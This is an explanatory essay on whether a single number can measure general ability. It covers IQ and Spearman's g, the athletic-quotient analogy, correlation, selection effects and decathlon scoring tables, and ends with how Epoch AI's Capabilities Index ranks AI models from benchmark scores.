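# Can one number measure general ability? The athletic quotient, general intelligence and the comparison of AI systems

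## What it means to give ability a single score

A general ability score is one number that summarizes how well a person or a machine performs across many different tasks. The best-known example is the intelligence quotient (IQ), which combines a person's results on a set of mental tests. Researchers and companies also rank artificial intelligence (AI) models by single scores computed from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Psychologists have argued since the early twentieth century about what such a number measures, and the same argument now applies to AI.

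Suppose someone asks whether a sprinter, a weightlifter or a marathon runner is the best athlete. Each beats the other two in one event. An "athletic quotient" (AQ), an imagined single score for overall athletic ability built the way IQ is built, could be used to rank them, but it is unclear what the ranking would mean. A company choosing between three AI models faces a similar problem when one writes the best code, another is strongest at mathematics and the third reads images most accurately. Instead of ranking the models, the company could keep a capability profile, which is a set of separate scores, one for each ability.

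### Standardised scores and correlations

Seconds and kilograms cannot be added together, so building a single score starts with removing the units. A standardised score does this by subtracting the group's mean from each result and dividing by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the results spread around the mean. If a group runs 100 metres in 12.0 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds, a runner who takes 11.0 seconds is two standard deviations faster than the mean. The runner's standardised score is +2, with the sign reversed so that higher means better. Modern IQ scores follow the same principle, but test publishers set the mean at 100 and the standard deviation at 15. An IQ of 130 is therefore also two standard deviations above the mean, a level that about 2 percent of people exceed.

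Standardised scores can be averaged, but the average depends on how much each event counts. In the invented scores below, the sprinter ranks first when every event counts equally, but the marathon runner moves from last to first if the marathon counts twice.

| Athlete | Sprint | Lift | Marathon | Average, equal weights | Average, marathon counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprinter | +2.5 | +0.5 | −1.0 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
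| Weightlifter | +0.5 | +2.5 | −1.5 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Marathon runner | −0.5 | −1.5 | +3.0 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

The effect of the choice of weights depends on whether people who do well at one event also tend to do well at the others, which correlation measures. The correlation between two tests, r, is the average over the group of the product of each person's two standardised scores. It runs from −1 to +1. It is positive when people above the mean on one test tend to be above it on the other, negative when they tend to be below it, and near zero when the two scores have no straight-line relation. The square of r is the share of the variance (the squared standard deviation) in one test that can be predicted from the other, so a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to 25%.

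A correlation matrix is a table of the correlations between every pair of tests in a set. If all the correlations are positive, the set shows a positive manifold. The English psychologist Charles Spearman published the classic example in 1904. He took the exam rankings of boys at a preparatory school, adjusted them for age, and compared them with the school's ranking of the boys in music and with a test of how small a difference in pitch each boy could hear.

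| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.83 | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | | 0.40 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | |

All fifteen correlations are positive, and they fall in a fairly regular order from classics down to music. Spearman concluded that different branches of intellectual activity all draw, to varying degrees, on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". He later called this common element the general factor, or g.

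The table was weak evidence. Its pitch correlations rest on the 22 boys who took music lessons. When Spearman corrected for measurement error, one formula gave a correlation of 1.04 between the common element in school subjects and that in pitch and music, although no correlation can exceed 1. A second method gave 0.96, and Spearman averaged the two to 1.00. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* (Holden and Tanenbaum, 2023) also points out that the pupils came from a narrow slice of society. The pattern itself has held up much better than the sample would suggest. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* (2019), a study of a widely used adult intelligence test, counts the positive manifold among the most replicated findings in psychology.

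IQ testing developed separately, out of a practical need. Alfred Binet's 1905 scale used 30 items to gauge a child's intellectual capacity, and its 1908 revision expressed the result as a mental level. Later testers divided this "mental age" by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100, hence the word "quotient". An IQ is a composite score, a single number that combines several results under a chosen rule. It is usually close to a person's estimated position on g, but g itself is derived from an analysis of correlations.

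### The first principal component

A standard way to look for one dimension in a correlation matrix is to find the first principal component. Each test is given a weight, and each person's standardised scores are multiplied by these weights and added up. The first principal component is the weighted sum with the largest variance across the group. The squared weights must add up to one, because otherwise doubling every weight would increase the variance.

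A test's loading measures how strongly the test is tied to the component, and is usually the correlation between the two. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), a study of AI benchmark scores, instead uses the word for the test's weight in the component. Five equally important tests would each have a weight of about 0.45 even if they all correlated almost perfectly with the component, so a loading that looks modest in one paper may be very high by the standards of another.

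The share of variance that the first component captures has a simple formula when all the tests correlate equally. Take k tests, with every pair correlating at r, where r is positive:

share = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

Because the tests are interchangeable, each gets the same weight, 1/√k. The unweighted sum of the scores has variance k + k(k − 1)r, because each of the k tests contributes 1 and each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs of different tests contributes r. Applying the weights divides this variance by k, leaving 1 + (k − 1)r. Dividing again by the tests' total variance, which is also k, gives the share, [1 + (k − 1)r]/k.

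If ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.5, the first principal component captures 5.5 of the 10 units of variance, or 55%. Each test has a loading of 0.74 on that component, the square root of 0.55. The other nine components capture 5% each, so the first is eleven times as large as any other, even though each test predicts only a quarter of the variance in any other test.

| Correlation between every pair | 5 tests | 10 tests | 50 tests |
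|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 28% | 19% | 12% |
| 0.3 | 44% | 37% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 55% | 51% |

The first component's percentage of the variance means little without the number of tests, because small sets of tests produce high percentages. Five unrelated tests still yield a first component with 20% of the variance. As the number of tests grows, the share falls towards r, the average correlation between them. Spearman's fifteen correlations average 0.61, for which the formula gives 68%, but they come from only six measures.

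The share of variance attributed to a single factor also depends on the method. Unlike principal component analysis, common-factor analysis divides each test's variance into a part it shares with the other tests through the factor and a part unique to that test. The factor has to account only for the shared part. *Constructs, Components, and Factor models*, a chapter of William Revelle's psychometrics textbook, shows the effect on an artificial set of six tests, using a correlation matrix built from known factor loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Common-factor analysis recovers those loadings exactly and attributes 45% of the variance to the factor. The first principal component of the same matrix accounts for 52% and gives the weakest test a loading of 0.50 instead of 0.40. In the ten-test example above, common-factor analysis would give 50% where the component gives 55%.

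Published percentages from the two methods are therefore not directly comparable. In *Defining intelligence*, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) put the average correlation between human mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50 and the general factor's share of total variance at 35 to 50%. Krakauer gives 40 to 60% for the first principal component. The difference in method would make Krakauer's figures higher even if the people and tests were identical.

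### Convenience, pattern and cause

People who defend or attack a single score often have different claims in mind: that the score is convenient, that the data contain a general factor, or that one underlying cause produces that factor. Each claim needs different evidence.

A single score used only for convenience requires the least from the data. Anyone can combine any set of results, related or not, and the number may serve its purpose well. Kovacs and Conway (2019) compare IQ with socioeconomic status, which combines income, education and social standing, and they accept that such indices are useful in practice. Socioeconomic status is a summary of these measures, so nobody supposes that a high status causes a person's high income.

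The correlation matrix shows whether the data contain a general factor. If every correlation is positive, there must be one, because a matrix with only positive entries always has a first component in which every weight has the same sign. Kovacs and Conway therefore regard g, as a statistic, as a more sophisticated way of restating that the tests correlate positively. That is a fair description, but it leaves out how large the factor is. Ten tests that all correlate with one another at 0.1 have a general factor that captures only 19% of the variance.

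Negative correlations change what the first component means. If good sprinters tended to be poor marathon runners, the first component of those two events would weight one positively and the other negatively. A high score would then indicate a type of athlete rather than better overall ability.

The claim that the scores have a single cause goes well beyond what the matrix shows. In *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*, Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014) describe a principal component as just a convenient weighted total whose structure comes entirely from the data. They contrast this with a factor model, which, read literally, posits something "out there" that makes the scores go up and down together.

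*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (2017) gives an example of each interpretation. If several mediocre thermometers are put in many different places, their readings will correlate. A factor analysis will find one factor, temperature, which is a physical quantity that causes the readings. An economic index also condenses many correlated figures into one, but differences in economic success cause differences in the index, not the other way around.

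A table of correlations can look much the same in both cases, and several rival theories of human intelligence reproduce the positive manifold without assuming a single cause. So g explains the correlations statistically, but it has not been shown to cause them. Kovacs and Conway call confusing statistical with causal explanation an "illusion of explanation".

The distinction matters when someone changes the tests. If a single cause exists, any suitable set of tests will measure it, and swapping one test for another affects only the precision. If the score is only an index, changing the tests changes the index. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom conclude that in this case no index is best in general, and that people should choose one mainly for how well it predicts the outcomes they care about.

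### A factor describes a group

Every quantity above depends on differences between the members of a group. The runner with a score of +2 among club athletes might score −2 among Olympic finalists at the same speed. If everyone in a group had the same strength, strength would contribute nothing to any correlation, even if it mattered a lot in every event. A group that mixed small children with adults would show a very strong general factor for sport, mostly because the adults were better at everything.

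The same holds for g. Gignac and Szodorai, following the psychologist Arthur Jensen, contrast it with psychological processes such as memory, which a researcher can study in one person. Hermann Ebbinghaus discovered basic facts about learning and forgetting by testing only himself. He could not have found g that way, because finding it requires correlating the test scores of different people. One person can have a position on the factor relative to others, much as a runner has a place in a race. This doesn't mean that the person contains some amount of a substance called g, although *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* notes that the theory of general intelligence does go from a statistic about groups to an ability inside each individual.

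Finding out whether abilities also vary together within one person requires repeated testing. In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) gave 101 people nine tests of working memory, processing speed and memory for events, on 100 occasions over six months. When people did slightly better than usual on one test on a given day, they also tended to some extent to do better on the others, but these links were weaker than those found by comparing different people. Gignac and Szodorai think the overlap makes a common basis for different abilities plausible, though they grant that the sample was small and the tests were too alike to measure general intelligence well.

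The choice of group needs particular care with AI models. Krakauer observes that models are not independent draws from a population, since developers build each one to improve on those before it. Because early models do badly on every test and recent ones do well, test scores are more strongly correlated in any list that spans several years. A model far above the average in such a list may be ordinary among models released in the same month.

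## The athletic quotient argument and the statistical reply

The athletic quotient argument took its present form in an online debate about IQ in March 2017. Its proponents accepted that IQ is partly inherited, changes little in adulthood and correlates with school results, income and health. They disputed what sort of measurement an IQ is, and how much we can infer about exceptional achievement from a very high one.

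They held that IQ, as a measurement, is more like a decathlon score than like height. A tape measure gives a person's height in a single reading, and people rank in the same order whether it shows centimetres or inches. A decathlon score combines points from ten running, jumping and throwing events, and an IQ usually combines results from several subtests, such as vocabulary, arithmetic and spatial puzzles. Other tests of mental ability, such as university entrance exams, rank people in a similar but not identical order, as two different sets of athletic events would.

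On achievement, they argued that a composite score will not identify the best person in the world at any one activity. If AQ came from decathlon results, Ashton Eaton, who won the Olympic decathlon in 2012 and 2016, would have one of the highest AQs. But most people would name someone like the footballer Lionel Messi or the basketball player LeBron James as the greatest living athlete. Messi might be in the top 2 percent for AQ, but that would not explain how he changes direction with the ball before defenders can react. Similarly, the chess champion Magnus Carlsen probably has a high IQ, but some of the players he beats probably have higher ones.

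People often reason in the opposite direction, from the achievement to the score. Popular articles credit Albert Einstein with an IQ of 205 to 225 without citing any test. If such a figure was inferred from his physics, it cannot also explain his physics. On the modern scale, 205 is seven standard deviations above the mean. In a normal distribution, about one person in 780 billion would score that high.

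The comparison with sport predates this debate. In a version from 2007, a scout tests recruits on the bench press, sprints, jumps and hand-eye coordination, then adds up the results. A baseball club would have little use for the total, because it wants to know how well a recruit will play baseball. Height helps a basketball player and hinders a jockey, so each sport would need its own weighting of traits.

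Macmillan's psychology textbook chapter *What Is Intelligence?* begins with Michael Jordan, who was basketball's Most Valuable Player five times but played one poor season of professional baseball. It uses him to introduce a dispute between Spearman and Louis Thurstone, an American psychologist who in 1938 proposed seven "primary mental abilities" in place of g. The chapter paraphrases Thurstone's view with an analogy to sport, in which baseball and basketball are games but there is "no game called athletics".

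The textbook's answer is that Jordan had both specific skills, which made him better at basketball than at baseball, and general athleticism, which let him outperform 99.9% of people at either sport. It describes mental abilities as a similar hierarchy, with g at the top, a few broad abilities in the middle and skills specific to each task at the bottom. The 99.9% figure is a guess, but it is consistent with a poor season against professional baseball players.

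### The sports quotient

Commenters had a similar argument in August 2014 under *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, an essay on whether AI researchers overestimate the chances of building a general intelligence. They called the imagined score a "sports quotient". One commenter thought such a quotient obviously exists, because a person who weighs 500 pounds would usually lose to someone who weighs 150 at tennis, basketball, sprinting, cross-country running and football, and a person with a bad leg would struggle at almost any sport.

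An opponent replied that Olympic athletes have very different bodies. Coaches once believed in a single ideal athletic build, but they now look for the body that suits each sport. On this view, a sports quotient could show whether someone plays several sports reasonably well, but not how likely they are to excel at one. The other side answered that Olympians are one in millions, and at that level tiny differences decide who wins. If grades on a graduate mathematics course predicted Fields Medals better than an IQ test did, that would not show that IQ is meaningless.

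The two sides were describing different groups, the whole population and Olympic athletes. In the whole population, age, illness, weight and fitness vary widely and affect nearly every sport, so most results should correlate positively. Hardly any Olympians are old, ill or unfit, so build and specialised training account for much more of the difference between them.

The case for the athletic quotient is still weaker than it looks, because its examples come from the bottom of the range of athletic ability. They show that a severe handicap lowers nearly every result, but not that the better sprinter among healthy adults is usually the better archer. An athletic quotient could separate fit people from unfit people very well and still be almost useless for comparing two fit people.

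### Why the top scorers differ

Critics of the athletic quotient argument reply that the top performers on two traits are usually different people when the correlation between the traits is below 1, whatever causes that correlation. Lewis (2014), in *Why the tails come apart*, illustrates this with examples from sport and income. The tennis players with the fastest serves on record are very good, but they are not the best players of their time, and thousands of American men are taller than the average professional basketball player but do not play professionally.

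The size of the effect follows from the correlation. If two standardised scores, X and Y, have a joint normal distribution with correlation r, a person who scores x on the first has an expected score on the second of

E(Y | X = x) = r · x

If two traits correlate at r = 0.8, someone 4 standard deviations above the mean on one is expected to be 3.2 above the mean on the other. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. About one person in 32,000 reaches +4, but about one in 1,500 reaches +3.2. Individuals scatter around the expected value with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), here 0.6, so someone at +4 on the first trait has only about a 9% chance of reaching +4 on the second. Regression to the mean works the same way in both directions, so it doesn't show which trait causes the other.

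The gap in rank also depends on how many people there are. The top scorer among 100 people is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. At r = 0.8, that person's expected score on the other trait is +2.0, which about two of the 100 exceed. The top scorer among a billion people is about 6 standard deviations above the mean and has an expected score of +4.8 on the other trait, which about 800 people exceed. The traits and their causes are the same in both cases. We therefore learn almost nothing about what IQ is from the fact that the world's best chess player does not have the world's highest IQ.

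Lewis explains the effect with a toy model in which wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent of each other. Suppose 10 people are 4 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence and about 500 are 3 above. The most conscientious of the 10 will typically be at about +1.5 for conscientiousness, for a total of 5.5. The most conscientious of the 500 will be at about +3.0, for a total of 6.0. The richest person therefore probably comes from the larger group, even though the smaller group is richer on average and high intelligence is never a disadvantage in the model.

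Basketball is a more realistic case. A reader of *Why the tails come apart* estimated that the best ten players from the 1,000 tallest Americans aged 20 to 34 would be about as good as the best ten from the next 100,000 tallest. The first team would be about 4 inches taller on average, but the second would be drawn from 100 times as many people. Height matters a great deal in basketball, but it would not reliably identify the best player.

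The essay mistakenly treats the cosine of the angle between two variables as R², when it is r. It therefore says that when R² is 0.5, someone who scores +4 on one trait has an expected score of +2 on the other. An R² of 0.5 means a correlation of about 0.71, so the expected score is +2.8. It would be +2 if the correlation were 0.5. A reader pointed out the mistake, which does not undermine the argument.

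The same person can come top on two correlated traits. For normal distributions with correlation r, the better of two people on one trait is also better on the other with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, or about 80% at r = 0.8. The chance that one person comes top on both traits falls towards zero as the group grows, but it can stay high in groups of ordinary size if the correlation is very strong. Distributions with much heavier tails can behave differently. In one reader's simulation of these, the most extreme scores on one variable predicted the most extreme scores on the other very well.

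The reply also does not rule out real trade-offs, in which a change that improves one ability worsens another in the same athlete. Lewis thinks these are probably common. For example, extra height may eventually make a basketball player less agile. But the top scorers would differ even without a trade-off, so the fact that they differ is not evidence of one.

### What selection does to correlations

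Comparing only champions, or only professionals, creates a related problem. Range restriction is the weakening of a correlation when someone examines only a narrow, selected group. If selection is on one of the two traits, the new correlation is

r′ = rs / √(1 − r² + r²s²)

where s is the trait's standard deviation in the selected group divided by its standard deviation in everyone. People more than 2 standard deviations above the mean on a trait, the top 2.3 percent, differ much less from one another on it than people in general do, so s is only 0.34. A correlation of 0.8 in the whole population then falls to 0.41 among them.

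Selection has not changed the relation between the traits. An extra standard deviation on the first still goes with an average of 0.8 standard deviations more on the second, and individuals still scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 0.6. Selection has removed most of the variation in the first trait but not the scatter, which now accounts for a larger share of the differences in the second. Selection elsewhere in the range has the same effect. Among the middle 10 percent of people on the first trait, a correlation of 0.8 falls to about 0.10.

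Selecting people on the total of two scores has a stronger effect and can make a positive correlation negative. Someone with a low score on one test can reach a high total only with a very high score on the other, so among the people selected, low scores on one test tend to go with high scores on the other. This is a form of Berkson's paradox.

The arithmetic is easiest with the sum of the two standardised scores and the difference between them. In the whole population the sum has variance 2(1 + r), the difference has variance 2(1 − r), and the two are uncorrelated. The correlation between the original scores is

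r = (variance of sum − variance of difference) / (variance of sum + variance of difference)

At r = 0.5, the sum has a variance of 3 and the difference has a variance of 1, so the correlation is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. Keeping only the people whose sum is in the top half reduces the variance of the sum to about 1.09, 36% of the original, and leaves the variance of the difference at 1. The correlation falls to 0.09/2.09, or about 0.04. Stricter selection makes the sum vary less than the difference, so the correlation becomes negative.

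The table gives the correlation that remains in the selected group, assuming normal distributions.

| Correlation in everyone | People kept | Selected on one trait | Selected on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Top 50% | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 0.8 | Top 20% | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | Top 2.3% | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | Top 50% | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | Top 20% | 0.26 | −0.21 |
| 0.5 | Top 2.3% | 0.19 | −0.49 |
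| 0 | Top 50% | 0 | −0.47 |
| 0 | Top 20% | 0 | −0.64 |
| 0 | Top 2.3% | 0 | −0.79 |

Simulations give similar results. Sackett, Lievens and colleagues (2007), in *A cautionary note on the effects of range restriction on predictor intercorrelations*, generated 1,000 cases and kept the half with the highest totals. Among those kept, a correlation of 0.50 fell to 0.05, and a correlation of zero became −0.47. In an example from *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, selecting 20% of 1,000 applicants by the sum of two unrelated scores produced a correlation of −0.71 between the scores of those selected.

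How far the correlation falls depends on the selection rule. When Sackett and colleagues gave the first test three times the weight of the second, the correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.13 instead of 0.05. When they eliminated the lowest scorers on one test and then the lowest remaining scorers on the other, it fell only to 0.35, because a high score on one test could no longer make up for a low score on the other.

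Sackett and colleagues also found the effect in real admissions data. Belgian medical and dental schools admitted about 30% of applicants, using a total score that included a science knowledge test and a test of general cognitive ability. Among the 1,787 students who passed and enrolled, the two tests correlated at only 0.13. After the researchers corrected for selection on the total, the estimated correlation among all applicants was 0.46. The standard correction, which assumes selection on one test, would have raised the correlation only to 0.16. Someone who looked only at the enrolled students could have concluded that scientific knowledge and general ability are barely related.

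A weak or negative correlation among elite performers is therefore poor evidence either against a general factor in the population or for a trade-off between abilities. The same caution applies to elite decathletes, who qualify on total points, and to rankings that list only the AI models with the highest average scores. If one model on such a list is stronger at coding and another at mathematics, the difference may partly result from selecting models by their average score.

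### What remains of the argument

The claim that IQ is more like a decathlon score than like height accurately describes how people calculate IQ, but it overstates the contrast with height. Height readings vary with posture and the time of day, and height is itself the sum of the lengths of the legs, trunk, neck and head, whose proportions differ between people and run in families. Some intelligence tests, such as Raven's Progressive Matrices, use only one kind of item. The comparison between centimetres and inches is also unfair to IQ, because changing the unit of height is like moving the IQ mean from 100 to 500, which would not change anyone's rank either. Replacing the subtests is closer to ranking people by arm span instead of height.

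Height in centimetres still has the advantage of meaning the same thing whoever else is in the group, while an IQ is relative to a reference population. None of this shows whether IQ has a single underlying cause, because a composite score can have one. For example, the average of several thermometer readings is a composite, but one temperature causes all the readings.

How well the analogy fits depends on how athletic abilities actually correlate. Critics of the argument point out that mental tests show a positive manifold and a large general factor even when the tasks look very different, and that attempts to devise wholly separate intelligences have repeatedly ended with tests that correlate with g. They expect athletic tests to look different, with endurance and muscular strength perhaps pulling against each other. If they are right, AQ would be a worse summary than IQ, and the analogy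 would make IQ look less coherent than it is. Others doubt that endurance and strength conflict much in practice. Results from real athletes can help to decide this, whereas a list of famous champions cannot. (James Flynn, an intelligence researcher, used the decathlon for a separate purpose, to explain how scores on different mental tests can rise at different rates over time.)

In recent philosophy, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues against placing intelligence on a single line. It predicts that AI systems will be superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others. It treats general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many environments, rather than as one unified capacity. Positive correlations between people's test scores are not evidence against this view, because they need not hold for AI systems. *The metaphor/myth of general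 intelligence* likewise argues that g describes correlations between human abilities and does not show that humans are good at everything.

A composite will not identify the best in the world, but neither will any other imperfect predictor. Even a test of the exact mental skill that chess demands, if one existed, would not put Carlsen first unless it correlated almost perfectly with playing strength. A composite's failure to rank him first therefore does not show that a narrow talent explains his success better than general ability does. A narrow talent might be the better explanation, but showing this would require separate evidence.

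Supporters of the argument reply that talent scouts do identify future stars. The football club Barcelona recruited Messi as a child, and LeBron James was on the cover of *Sports Illustrated* while still at school. In both cases people had watched the player play his sport, which is much closer to the success they were predicting than any test of general athletic ability. A fair assessment of scouting would also count the promising children who never became stars.

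Much of the remaining disagreement comes from confusing two statements: that a specific ability is a better predictor than a general score, and that it adds to the prediction. Suppose a general score correlates with success in some field at 0.6, a specific test correlates with success at 0.5, and the two tests correlate with each other at 0.5. The general score alone accounts for 36% of the variance in success and the specific test alone for 25%. The share for both together is

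R² = (a² + b² − 2abc) / (1 − c²)

where a and b are the two tests' correlations with success and c is their correlation with each other. This gives 41%. The specific test adds 5 percentage points, so a selector should use it, even though the general score is the better predictor of the two. With other numbers the order reverses. If the general score correlated with success at 0.5 and the specific test at 0.7, the specific test would account for 49% alone and the general score would add only 3 points.

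Defenders of the general factor sometimes fail to square a correlation to find the share of variance it explains. One argument in the 2017 debate was that any predictor correlated with success at 0.25 or more must already explain most of the variance, leaving no room for a better one. This argument uses the square root of the correlation instead of its square. A correlation of 0.25 explains about 6% of the variance, and a predictor needs a correlation above 0.71 to explain more than half.

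There is good evidence that specific abilities can add to what general ability predicts. In the late 1970s the psychologist Julian Stanley tested the spatial ability of 563 participants in the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, an American project that follows gifted children into adulthood. Those who later obtained patents had about the same spatial ability as those who published in science and technology, but lower mathematical and verbal scores. Those who published in the arts, humanities, law or social sciences had the lowest spatial scores. These children were all exceptional, so they differed less in overall ability than children in general, and their relative strengths could matter more.

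Range restriction can mislead defenders of a general score as well as its critics. Psychologists long corrected the correlations between cognitive tests and job performance upwards because employers had already screened out weak applicants. *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance*, an article from SIOP, a professional association of workplace psychologists, reports that later research by Sackett and colleagues found that earlier reviews had overstated the validity of many selection methods and the advantage of cognitive ability over the others. HumRRO, an American personnel research organisation, reports that the corrections had been systematically too large and that structured interviews may predict job performance best. A correlation that is low among people who got the job may be higher among all applicants, but the size of the correction must be based on how the employer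 actually chose them.

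## Ways of turning many results into one number

Anyone who builds a composite score has to decide which results to include, how to put them on a common scale and how to combine them. These decisions can change who comes first. The decathlon's officials publish their decisions as formulas, so anyone can check how each one affects the score.

### The decathlon tables

Let P be a decathlete's result in one event: a time, a height or a distance. For the four runs, the athlete earns

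points = A × (B − P)^C

and for the six jumps and throws

points = A × (P − B)^C

An athlete's total is the sum of the ten scores. In *Decathlon*, Barrow lists the constants and calculates the performance needed to earn 900 points in each event, which would make a world-class total of 9,000. Times are in seconds, jumps in centimetres and throws in metres.

| Event | A | B | C | Result worth 900 points |
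|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 25.4347 | 18 | 1.81 | 10.83 s |
| Long jump | 0.14354 | 220 | 1.40 | 7.36 m |
| Shot put | 51.39 | 1.5 | 1.05 | 16.79 m |
| High jump | 0.8465 | 75 | 1.42 | 2.10 m |
| 400 metres | 1.53775 | 82 | 1.81 | 48.19 s |
| 110 metres hurdles | 5.74352 | 28.5 | 1.92 | 14.59 s |
| Discus | 12.91 | 4 | 1.10 | 51.4 m |
| Pole vault | 0.2797 | 100 | 1.35 | 4.96 m |
| Javelin | 10.14 | 7 | 1.08 | 70.67 m |
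| 1500 metres | 0.03768 | 480 | 1.85 | 4 min 7.4 s |

B is the result an athlete must beat to score, which is 18 seconds in the 100 metres. A converts seconds, centimetres or metres into points. C sets how much more an improvement is worth to a good athlete than to a poor one. If C were 1, every extra centimetre would earn the same. In the high jump, where C is 1.42, an extra centimetre is worth less than one point at 75 centimetres and nearly ten points at 2.20 metres. In the shot put, where C is only 1.05, the 11th metre earns 60 points and the 16th earns 62.

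World Athletics (formerly the IAAF), the sport's governing body, sets these numbers. Originally, points rose in a straight line with performance, and a top performance such as the world record earned 1,000. Chèze's *Decathlon Rules* lists nine principles that officials agreed in 1983 for the present tables. One was that results of similar quality and difficulty should earn about the same points in every event. Another was that the best athletes' totals should stay near 8,500, so part of the calibration exists only to keep new scores in line with old ones. The new tables still changed the world record. Daley Thompson missed it by one point when he won the 1984 Olympic title, but became the record holder a year later because the new tables raised his score slightly.

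The tables have stayed the same since, even when events have changed. Woolf, Ansley and Bidgood (2007) point out in *Grouping of Decathlon Disciplines* that a change to the men's javelin in January 1986 made points harder to earn, and that the tables make no allowance for it. World Athletics (2025) confirmed that the scoring system "remains unchanged".

### Which events count for more

All ten events formally count equally, but critics have long argued that some are easier to score points in. Westera (2006), in *Decathlon, towards a balanced and sustainable performance assessment method*, concluded that the scoring tables favour the sprints over the throws and the 1500 metres. García-Roca, García-Manso and colleagues (2022), in *Performance analysis of the events groups as a predictor of high-level decathletes*, found that in 102 of the best decathlons on record, the long jump supplied an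 average of 11.2% of the points and the hurdles 11.0%, against 8.4% for the 1500 metres.

An event's share of the points is a poor guide to its influence on the result. If every athlete scored 950 in the long jump, the event would supply a large part of every total and decide nothing. A better measure is

influence = covariance of the event's points with the total / variance of the total

An event's influence is large when its scores vary widely and when the athletes who do well in it also do well in the other events. The ten influences add up to 1. The long jump supplied the most points, but it was also one of the events in which the athletes' scores differed least. In the 102 decathlons, the middle half of the long jump scores lay between 915 and 956 points.

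Whether the tables favour an event also depends on whose results set the standard. Chèze uses world records. Equalling the long jump record would score 1,312 points, and equalling the 1500 metres record would score 1,218. The 94-point gap is larger than the 76 points that separated silver from bronze at the 2017 World Championships. By this standard, the tables also appear to favour the discus. Jürgen Schult's throw of 74.08 metres, the world record when Barrow wrote, would score 1,383 points, while Usain Bolt's 100-metre record would score 1,202. If decathletes' results set the standard instead, the tables give the discus too few points.

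Chèze believes that no scientific or philosophical argument can settle which group to use. The dispute continues. *Fair Decathlon Model. Part 1*, a 2026 proposal from Decathlon 2000, uses decathletes as the standard. In *Fair Decathlon Model Discussion*, Crawford calls the definition of a "comparable performance" the greatest remaining challenge.

The choice of events affects the total as much as the constants do. Barrow notes that results in the 100 metres, 400 metres, hurdles and long jump all depend heavily on sprinting speed. Even with perfectly fair scoring tables, the total would therefore count speed four times and endurance only once, in the 1500 metres.

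The exponent C can also change who ranks higher. When Barrow wrote, Roman Šebrle's 9,026 points and Tomáš Dvořák's 8,994 were the two best totals on record. Westera calculated that if C were 2 in every event, with A and B refitted to past results, Dvořák would lead by 9,468 to 9,318. Both men would probably have trained differently under such tables, since decathletes prepare for the events that earn the most points.

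### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is fitted

Officials choose the decathlon's constants. Epoch AI, a research organisation, instead estimates most of the constants in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single capability scale for AI models, from the results themselves. The method comes from item response theory, which test designers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. It gives each AI model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and joins them with an S-shaped curve:

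expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the expected score rises with ability around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and a model with an ability of 150 should score 59% and 72%.

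The same curve converts scores into abilities. Scores of 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI both correspond to an ability of about 150. Epoch can therefore compare a model that took only the first test with a model that took only the second, provided that enough other models link the two tests.

Such links are necessary because most scores are missing. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A complete table would have held 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths of it was empty. The current version covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

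Before fitting, Epoch rescales the scores so that random guessing gives a score of zero and faulty questions don't lower a model's score. (An early version of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, had an error rate of 43% in its lower tiers.) Ho and colleagues then chose the abilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. Epoch now uses Bayesian estimation, which produces a range of plausible values for each ability instead of one best guess.

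The benchmark scores alone cannot determine the scale. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling the abilities and difficulties while halving the slopes. Epoch therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale traditionally set the freezing and boiling points of water at 0 and 100. These two scores have no margin of error, and every other model's margin describes its position relative to them. In Epoch AI's figures from mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 has an ECI of 162.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.7, but their 90% intervals, 159.3 to 165.8 and 159.0 to 164.9, overlap so much that there is little reason to rank one above the other.

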